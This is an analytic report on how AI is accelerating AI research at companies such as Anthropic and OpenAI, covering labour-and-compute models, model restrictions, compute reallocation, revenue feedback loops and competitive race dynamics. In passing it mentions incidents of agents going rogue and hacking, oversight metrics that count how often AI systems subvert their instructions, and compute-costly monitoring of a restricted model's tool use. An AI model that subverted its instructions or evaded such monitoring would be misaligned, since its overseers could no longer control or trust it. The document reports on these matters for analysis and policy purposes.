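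Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In an early November filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but had no part in that review.

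### How much labour a doubling requires

Cotra argues that a doubling of progress would imply that AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability comes from training compute and algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their labour must increase by a larger factor than algorithmic progress does. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, labour must increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times.

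The statistical estimates of how labour and compute combine are too uncertain to justify a single set of weights. The table applies the earlier formula for research output to the same question, with experimental compute growing no faster than before.

| How labour and experimental compute combine | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, equal weights | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
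| σ = 1, equal weights (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| σ = 1, two thirds of the weight on compute | 8 times | 27 times |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, the last row must be wrong, at least for Anthropic in 2026. Either labour can replace experiments better than that row implies, or AI also reduced the resources needed for experiments.

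Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. This raises the estimate for today to roughly tenfold, though Cotra thinks much higher or lower values are plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, since the range in the table is wide enough to fit almost any answer the staff might have given.

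If the gain is tenfold, a ban on AI labour would hurt more than the 40 percent calculation suggests. With equal weights, a tenfold loss of labour would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 3.2. In the example where algorithms sped up threefold, they now account for three quarters of all progress, so the overall pace would fall by about half. A company that lost AI help would face today's harder problems with little more than the staff it had when the problems were easier. A rule that covered only unreleased models would do less harm, because the company's researchers could still use the public ones.

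### The figure that companies have not published

None of these records shows what companies give up to run their agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics for tracking automation and its effects on progress and oversight. They include familiar methods, such as tests of models on research tasks, randomised trials and staff surveys, and oversight metrics, such as how often AI systems subvert their instructions and what permissions they have. The paper recommends using several together because none tracks automation perfectly.

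Two of the simpler metrics would help interpret the surveys. Records of how researchers spend their time would replace the guess that they used to spend half of it coding, and would show which tasks now slow them down. Staff numbers would show how much of any acceleration came from hiring.

Two other measures, capital share and compute distribution, would together give the research inference share. Capital share is the part of research spending that goes to capital, here mostly computing power. Compute distribution is how a company divides that computing power among its uses. The invented company spends half of its research budget on chips and runs agents on a tenth of its research chips, so its research inference share is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. In September, Anthropic published an indicator of how it divides its computing power, but that indicator covered the split between AI research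 and safety research. Calculating the research inference share requires a breakdown that separates agents from experiments.

A published share would also make the other figures easier to interpret. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays might cost it 2 percent of its research budget or 40 percent. At 2 percent, only an extremely tight spending cap would affect the agents, while at 40 percent even a moderate cap would force the company to choose between agents and other research. GovAI's Chan and colleagues consider both metrics relatively straightforward for companies to track. Because the numbers are commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments could collect them in confidence and perhaps release only industry totals.

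## What happened when companies restricted their models

Two episodes from 2026 come closer than records of normal use to showing what a company would lose if its internal use of AI were limited. OpenAI suspended part of its training in July and restricted its strongest model in August. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public for months while its own staff used it. Both companies chose their own restrictions, and neither set out to limit AI research, so these are rough natural experiments at best.

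### What OpenAI stopped and what continued

On 20 July, after a security incident involving its own agents, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs used to execute code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

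On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. It then restricted Astra to research environments with stronger security. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them there, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, although smaller runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

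OpenAI restricted training while its staff kept using coding agents heavily, which is nearly the reverse of limiting internal use while training continues. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their record in August, so the restrictions evidently left researchers plenty to do. But that count doesn't separate small trials from large ones, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without saying how long the delays were.

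OpenAI's July halt on running advanced models in research clusters came closest to a limit on internal use. The company lifted it one workload at a time and published no estimate of how much the halt slowed research.

### Where the chips went

OpenAI reported that in August, in the week after the Astra restriction, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. It says this increase offset about 85 percent of the fall.

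The company did not give Astra's share of the total, but the three percentages imply it. If a is the share before the restriction, then

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

which gives a ≈ 0.25. With the starting total set at 100, the allocation changed roughly as follows:

| Models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
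| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

The shares and the total are inferences from rounded figures, but the rounding has little effect on them. An offset anywhere between 80 and 90 percent would mean the total fell by 1 to 3 percent.

A restriction on one model can therefore leave nearly all the chips at work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that such restrictions may move compute to other research without slowing AI development overall. But the chips that moved may have become less useful, since OpenAI presumably gave them to Astra because it expected more from them there. If every chip was equally useful before the restriction and the ones that moved achieved half as much on weaker models, the effect on research would be the same as losing about 9 percent of the chips. If the moved chips achieved nothing, it would be the same as losing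 15 percent. OpenAI's data on chips is not enough to determine where the loss fell between 2 and 15 percent.

The data also cover only reinforcement learning, not initial training, running coding agents or serving customers, so chips could have moved to or from any of these uses without appearing in the data. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. A quarter may therefore not be Astra's normal share, and some of the work the restriction displaced was not ordinary research.

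There was also no control group. Other models might have gained chips that week anyway, because teams were still recovering from the July shutdown. OpenAI describes the pattern only as "consistent with substitution" and adds that researchers reported finding other uses for the compute.

By contrast, the July shutdown affected a service that many workloads shared, and total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A rule covering every advanced model would leave a company with few substitutes, so the first weeks under it might look more like July than August. The later effects are harder to predict. A lasting limit would give a company more time to find ways around it than OpenAI's teams had, but researchers could not postpone the blocked experiments and catch up later, as they can when they expect a pause to end.

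### The cost of the safeguards

Some of OpenAI's measures were meant to outlast the pause. Since 7 August the company has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including outside training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it covers, though the proportion varies a lot between workloads.

If the invented company had to do this much monitoring with its 5,000 research inference chips, about 830 would run monitors and 4,170 would be left for agents. With λ = 0.5 and AI doing all the research, progress would be about 9 percent slower. A tenfold cut in agents would slow progress far more, by a factor of 3.2 under the same assumptions.

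The restriction's effect on Astra's release is unclear because outsiders don't know the original release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the restriction could delay the release, and a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September, with access starting with selected organisations.

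### One company at a time

After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. In April, the company had frozen all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it repaired them. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of these environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

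The April freeze fell within a period when METR estimates Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. A year of rapid progress can therefore include an interruption to one part of training. Without the freeze, the models might have improved even faster, or they might have improved more slowly if the repairs made later training more productive.

These pauses are weak evidence of what would happen if every company had to slow down. Each company could decide what to stop and when to restart, and other developers were free to continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* makes this point about the Astra figures, which come from a single company that wanted its restriction to work. A company that opposed a rule would have more reason to look for work the rule didn't cover. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue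 agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

### Mythos Preview inside and outside Anthropic

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview but not its internal use. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff got access to an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Anthropic had never before held such a review before allowing widespread internal use of a model. It then decided against a general release, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

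| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Weeks after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity | 6 |
| 9 June | The public, through a newer model of the same class | 15 |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the partner programme later grew by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. On 28 May the company announced that its safeguards had improved enough for a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the release on 9 June. The public received Fable 5, which blocks or limits help in risky fields. Vetted partners could use the same underlying model, offered as Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards.

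Throughout these 15 weeks, Anthropic could use Mythos-class models in its own research. Its staff used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, and they reported a fourfold gain in the March survey, before the company announced the partner programme. A ban on releasing the model would not have affected this use.

It is less clear how much the internal use sped up research. In April Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, partly because promising ideas still needed compute for testing. It thought doubling its pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported. In the first weeks, some employees said the model had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different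 in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Mythos 5, the next model, offers a weak before-and-after test because Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview during some of the work on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the older capability trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had. The company interpreted this as steady improvement with no further acceleration. Its unpublished measures also showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress.

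If internal use of Mythos Preview had dramatically sped up research, some sign of it might have appeared by June. But 15 weeks is a short time to affect a new model, and much of the work on Mythos 5 may have been finished before staff had Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just under twofold, which is consistent with a benefit that takes months to appear or one that came from newer models. Telling these apart would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had trained Mythos Preview but not used it.

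Even the June release gave outsiders less than Anthropic's researchers had. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems for large training runs. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers these requests instead. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. A company can therefore limit how customers use a model for AI research while letting its own staff use it for that purpose. Anthropic expects the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

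### How long companies use models before release

Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. There is no systematic record of these delays, and their length depends on the start and end points chosen. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* puts the end of GPT-4's initial training about seven months before its release, whereas OpenAI is usually said to have had the model in-house for six. For Mythos Preview, the delay is six weeks if partner access counts as release and 15 weeks if only public access does. Counting from the end of training would also miss some of the internal use, because staff were already using an early version.

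These few cases don't show whether delays are getting longer or shorter. But a shorter delay can now mean a larger gap between what insiders and outsiders can use. Anthropic notes that the length of tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months. At that rate, a six-month delay would give insiders models that can complete tasks 1.8 times as long. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a 15-week delay makes that 1.9 times. Fist and Khan worry that faster progress could widen this gap much further.

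A rule against internal use of unreleased models would have kept Mythos Preview from Anthropic's researchers for those 15 weeks, but they could still have used Opus 4.6, the best earlier model. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Fable 5 is somewhat more capable than Mythos Preview, so the rule would probably have slowed similar tasks by a little less than a factor of 1.8, well below the fourfold gain that staff reported over having no AI.

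## How public products feed AI research

A company that releases its models to the public can speed up AI research even if it doesn't use them internally. Sales pay for chips and staff, and they persuade investors to pay for more. Customers' conversations can become training data. Other developers can use a released model in their own research, and if the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can do so without asking. People who argue for limiting internal use assume that a company can keep selling its models without speeding up research in these ways.

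### From income to capability

The economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, from a better model to more income, more chips and a better model again, can run even if the algorithms stay the same. It accelerates without help if

(response of income to capability) × (response of capability to training compute) > 1

This assumes that a company adds chips at a rate proportional to its income. Cunningham and colleagues leave the measurement for later work, but their other numbers imply a threshold. They use 6.5 for both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so the threshold is the same as before, but for income: a rise of about 15 percent per index point.

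Anthropic's revenue has risen faster than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion at the start of 2025. By about June 2026 it was $47 billion, according to the investment data firm PitchBook (2026). The company's public models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, so revenue grew 27 percent per point. But Anthropic was also taking business from OpenAI, and the two companies' combined revenue grew only about fourteenfold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. That is 18 percent per point if capability rose by 16 points, and less if it rose by more. Some of that growth came from businesses just beginning to adopt AI, so the effect of capability alone must be smaller.

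In the full model, the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add up, and acceleration sustains itself when the total exceeds 1. If each point has made research 9 percent more productive, as estimated, the research loop contributes about 0.6. The economic loops would supply the other 0.4 if income rose by about 6 percent per point. A company could therefore be above the threshold even though its research loop is too weak to reach it alone. Ending internal use would remove the 0.6, and acceleration would then sustain itself only if the economic loops exceeded 1 on their own.

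Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the economic loop to the whole economy. Companies reinvest part of their output in chips, which run more AI workers, who produce more output and more research. Their summary of the work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that explosive growth requires AI to take over only 13 percent of tasks if it does so equally in every sector. At 8 percent, long-run growth doubles. These thresholds assume that the tasks left to people never slow down the rest, and growth in an economy just above 13 percent might still take many decades to become explosive. The paper's most dramatic result, a singularity within six years, requires full automation of software research, which a limit on internal use is meant to prevent.

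In this model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. Companies that design and make chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC, can use AI models as customers of AI companies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, guessed that full automation would give software research about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration alone, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These guesses leave out regulation and other human obstacles. A rule that covered only AI companies' internal use would leave the feedback loops in chip technology and chip production intact, although both are slower than the software loop.

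### Customers' money and investors' money

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in 2025 | $9 billion (December) | $13 billion (August) |
| Annualised revenue in 2026 | $81 billion (October) | Over $40 billion (August) |
| Growth in spending on compute | 4 times a year | 3 times a year |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) is the source for the October figure, and Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* is the source for the growth in spending. The rest comes from Josh You and Bye.

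Until recently, investors paid for most of Anthropic's expansion. The company had raised $126.8 billion by about June 2026, according to PitchBook. Its customers had paid less than about $35 billion by then, even assuming generously that revenue ran at $9 billion a year throughout 2025 and $47 billion a year from January 2026. Investors had therefore supplied at least 78 percent of this money, though Anthropic had not necessarily spent it all.

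By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion could have covered its spending on compute and infrastructure, which was nearly $10 billion by You's estimate. Anthropic still reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, which Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes largely to computing costs. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the revenue and loss together imply costs of about $40 billion, four times You's figure for compute. The difference may include non-cash accounting charges, so the loss is a poor guide to how much investors are paying now.

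Revenue from public products will have to pay for much of the computing capacity that AI companies add next. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, with about half due by the end of 2030. The total is 11 times its annualised revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) repeats, from a secondary source, a Financial Times calculation that a 20 percent after-tax return on these obligations would require $602 billion of revenue.

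Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A company could therefore keep buying chips for a while without releasing anything, if investors believed its unreleased models would eventually sell. A limit on internal use could also reduce investment, even if it did not restrict products, because investors might expect the next models to arrive later.

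### The wait for chips

Unlike better software, extra chips become useful only after someone builds a data centre and connects it to power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. That is more than Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Financing and building that much capacity can take years.

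The delay limits how fast gains can compound. At a reproduction number of 1.5, gains would grow 22 percent a year with a two-year wait for chips, compared with 125 percent a year with a six-month cycle of software research.

Companies shorten the wait by ordering chips before they have the customers to pay for them. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much erodes a company's margins, while buying too little forces it to turn customers away. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company would go bankrupt if it bought chips expecting its revenue to grow tenfold in a year and revenue grew only fivefold. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract, so they could leave much faster than the company could get out of its commitments.

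The supply of chips also limits the whole industry. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One company can grow faster than that by taking a larger share, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute still goes to uses other than frontier AI. But no company could keep increasing its share indefinitely, and not every developer could do so at once.

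The Information presents capital as the main bottleneck, in its account of a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses the example of Anthropic to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier developers, even though the cost of the company's planned infrastructure far exceeds its profits. Both could be right, since lenders may trust a leading developer more than a smaller company that rents out chips.

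In the short run, products take chips away from research. In April, Anthropic already lacked the capacity to meet demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. If the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips withdrew its products, it could double its research chips from 50,000, but only as long as investors were willing to replace the lost income. Public products can therefore slow research over a few months and speed it up over several years.

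### What companies learn from customers

When a customer rejects a model's answer or rewrites its code, the company can find out where the model fails and may be able to train the next model on the correction. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people underestimate this benefit, but gives no figures for it. Cunningham and colleagues model a data loop in which better AI systems attract more use, which generates data for building better ones. They found very few estimates even of how much companies spend on data.

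Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, the customer data that public products feed back into research could be important, but much of this progress doesn't require customers. Companies can also filter existing text better and build their own practice tasks, and AI agents can already build thousands of these tasks. Limiting internal use of AI would slow that work and could make customer data relatively more valuable.

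Companies train on only some of what customers type. Since 2023, OpenAI has by default excluded data that businesses and developers send through its API from training, while consumer ChatGPT users have to opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer apps to allow training on their chats, exempting business customers and developers. According to PitchBook, businesses provide 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Business customers therefore pay for most of its chips but supply little of its training data unless they choose to.

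### Released models in other hands

Outside researchers can use a released model to write code, run experiments and design chips. Their papers and open-source tools bring some of their discoveries back to the original developer. In the framework of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, such sharing could sustain the feedback even under a limit on internal use. Suppose that, under the limit, each gain at one laboratory led to only 0.2 of a further gain there and 0.4 at each of the others. With two laboratories, the total would be 0.6, below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining feedback. With three, it would be exactly 1.

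Developers try to stop rivals from benefiting from their public products. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using its services to train them. These terms are mainly meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and talent could let Chinese and open-model companies compete despite having far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The terms matter less to a university group that tests a new training method and publishes the result, which every developer can then use.

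Anthropic went further with Fable 5, whose classifiers detect requests for help with developing frontier models. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to this and described the opposite rule, under which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard does not want to slow AI down, but he argued that under this rule the frontier would by definition not advance.

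Progress would not stop, but it would probably be slower than it is now, because no company could use the best model until a competitor had released it. A rival could use the leader's model to build a better one and become the new leader. If it released that model, the old leader could use it in turn.

Terms of use and classifiers do little to restrict a model once its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download the model, train away its refusals and run it on their own chips, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Willison reported in November 2026 that a Qwen model running on a laptop could interpret model weights, which is a small part of AI research. Larger projects need far more chips, and a shortage of compute makes experiments harder for most outsiders. But the number of agents that the world's chips can run is growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in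 one year* that this capacity grew nearly twice as much as computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

Published weights would also create a gap in any rule that covered only a developer's own models. A company could obey the rule and still devote its research chips to agents that run on another developer's model.

### A year of more chips or more AI labour

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

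(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research labour and compute both double, so does the speed of AI research. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent, so Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This favours restricting research compute over restricting AI labour. But if the company bought the extra compute only because AI had sped up its researchers, AI was indirectly responsible for the acceleration from that compute too.

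The same equation allows a comparison between a company that freezes internal use while its compute triples and one that freezes its compute while AI labour grows. The assumptions are as follows:

- At the starting pace, algorithmic efficiency triples in a year.
- Labour and compute grow at a steady rate, and additions are useful immediately.
- Tripling compute means tripling both experimental compute and the compute for final training runs.
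- Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, and each doubling of the product adds 4.5 index points.
- Freezing internal use keeps total research labour, human and AI, at its starting level.
- Ideas do not get harder to find during the year.

| Research labour over the year | Compute over the year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
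| Triples | Triples | 7.4 times | 20 |
| Frozen | Triples | 4.1 times | 16 |
| Cut to a tenth on the first day | Triples | 1.5 times | 10 |
| Triples | Frozen | 4.5 times | 10 |
| Grows tenfold | Frozen | 9.1 times | 14 |
| Frozen | Frozen | 3 times | 7 |

The company loses about a fifth of the year's progress if it freezes internal use and about half if it freezes compute. Without new chips, labour would have to grow about 15-fold to match the company whose compute tripled. Even a company that lost nine tenths of its research labour would improve as much as one that tripled its labour but got no new chips.

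Most of this advantage comes from larger final training runs. If only experimental compute tripled, the company with frozen internal use would gain 9.2 points, slightly less than the 9.8 from tripling labour. The equation also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, with labour and compute weighted equally, no amount of extra labour could make up for the missing chips within the year.

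Over a longer period, extra labour helps more than extra compute if labour keeps growing fast enough. At the end of the first year, the company with ten times the labour is doing research 3.5 times as fast as at the start, compared with 1.6 times for the company with three times the compute. If both trends continued, the company with more labour would overtake the other during the second year. If its labour only tripled each year, it would still be behind at the end of the second year. These projections are less reliable than those for the first year because ideas would probably get harder to find, which would most slow the company with the fastest algorithmic progress.

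Most of the chips that arrive during the first year are also ones the company ordered earlier, based on past sales and investors' expectations. Restricting its products would therefore have little effect on its compute that year and a larger effect in later years, whereas limiting internal use would affect its research labour from the first day.

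## Why companies compete to automate their own research

If only one company limited its internal use of AI for research, rivals that kept using their agents could overtake it. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that AI should develop more slowly, yet their companies went on automating research, in large part because of the incentives they face.

### Research as the first job to automate

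Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. Researchers are also expensive and take years to train, whereas a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has a spare chip.

Nearly all the work in AI research happens on computers, so an agent needs no robot, and it can often test its own code within minutes. An AI company also owns the records of how its staff work, which it could use to train agents. To automate hospital administration, by contrast, it would first need a hospital's data and permission.

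The company also doesn't have to find a customer. Its own staff can use an unfinished model and work around the faults. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans no product before superintelligence, is the most extreme case. Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep everything it builds before then in-house.

Rivalry is only part of the motive. A company with no competitors would still want to build an agent that writes good research code, because such an agent also writes good code for customers.

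### What a lead is worth

Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company has the best AI researchers and uses them to get further ahead. The growth models suggest that the leader's advantage in efficiency can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and efficiency grows as Chan and colleagues project, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months and each later one about 76 percent as long as the one before. When the follower starts, the leader's algorithms are about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. When the leader completes its eighth doubling, after almost 17 months, they are about nine times as efficient.

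The lead is still three months, but much more progress now happens in that time. To lengthen the lead, the leader would need a further advantage, such as more revenue to spend on chips.

Imitation has the opposite effect. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Staff take ideas with them when they change employers. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before leaving the industry.

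Stolen weights would hurt a leading company more than departing staff would, because a thief with enough chips could run the AI systems that do its research. Anthropic is delaying its next model partly to protect that model's weights better.

A company can slow imitation by keeping its best models internal, so that rivals can't train their own models on the outputs. It loses sales by doing this, but its lead lasts longer, which gives companies a stronger reason to compete for the lead.

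### A game with two companies

Suppose that two equally advanced companies share profits of $100 billion. Each can automate its research as fast as possible or hold back. If only one automates, it takes $80 billion of the profits. But each company that automates raises the risk of a serious accident, at an expected cost of $20 billion to both companies, whoever causes it. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

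| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A automates | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B holds back, A gets 60 by automating and 50 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 10 by automating and 0 by holding back. A does better by automating in either case, and so does B. Both therefore automate and get 10 each, though they would have gotten 50 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

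Automating pays only if the amount a company gains by getting ahead ($30 billion here) exceeds the amount it expects to lose from its own automation ($20 billion). If fast imitation reduced the gain to $15 billion, a company that automated alone would get $45 billion, and both companies would do better to hold back. They would also do better to hold back if they put the expected loss at $35 billion. Two executives in the same position may therefore choose differently because one takes the risk more seriously. The table also leaves out everyone outside the two companies, who would suffer from an accident without sharing the profits.

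Competition can reward restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. In the example, a reputation for restraint would have to bring in more than $10 billion, through better staff or more customers, to end the race.

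### When restraint could hold

Companies face this choice again with each generation of models, so they can punish cheating. If each holds back until the other automates, and then automates for good, a company that cheats gains 10 once and loses 40 in every later round. Holding back is then better for any company that values each round's profits at least a fifth as much as the previous round's.

The punishment works only if the rival can still catch up. If one round's head start were permanent, a rival that automated in response would lose another 20 and win back no customers, so it would have no reason to retaliate. The company that cheated would then get 60 in every round. Companies therefore find it harder to trust one another the more they expect a lead to last.

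Such a deal between companies may also be illegal. Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

A credible check on the rival could change the outcome even in a single round. Suppose an inspector may catch a cheat early enough for the other company to start automating too, so that both get 10. With the numbers in the table, a company does better on average by not cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 20 percent. If a head start were worth 45 instead of 30, the chance would have to exceed 38 percent.

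Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see internal use, which customers and rivals cannot, but reporting what they learn about capabilities could make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is only just behind may neglect safety to get ahead. Evaluators would therefore do best to report whether a company is keeping to its limits without revealing how good its models are.

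A leading company can also slow down on its own and stay ahead until its lead runs out. According to the rough calculation from METR's figures, Anthropic might progress about 40 percent more slowly without AI. If two companies normally progress at the same pace, a leader that slowed by this much would lose a three-month lead in seven and a half months and a nine-month lead in almost two years. Both periods would be shorter if the rival sped up or copied the leader.

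According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. In September, Amodei wrote that this lead limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Even if Lifland overestimates the time needed, three months is not long for one American company to solve a hard safety problem.

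### What the companies are building

OpenAI has the most explicit goal. It has built its "research intern" and aims to develop by March 2028 an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). But OpenAI has also written that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

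Anthropic reports its progress as the share of research that Claude "leads", which it puts at 26 percent, and has encouraged competitors to publish similar figures. It has not said how close it is to full autonomy. Elon Musk of xAI said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as the company's Grok models improved.

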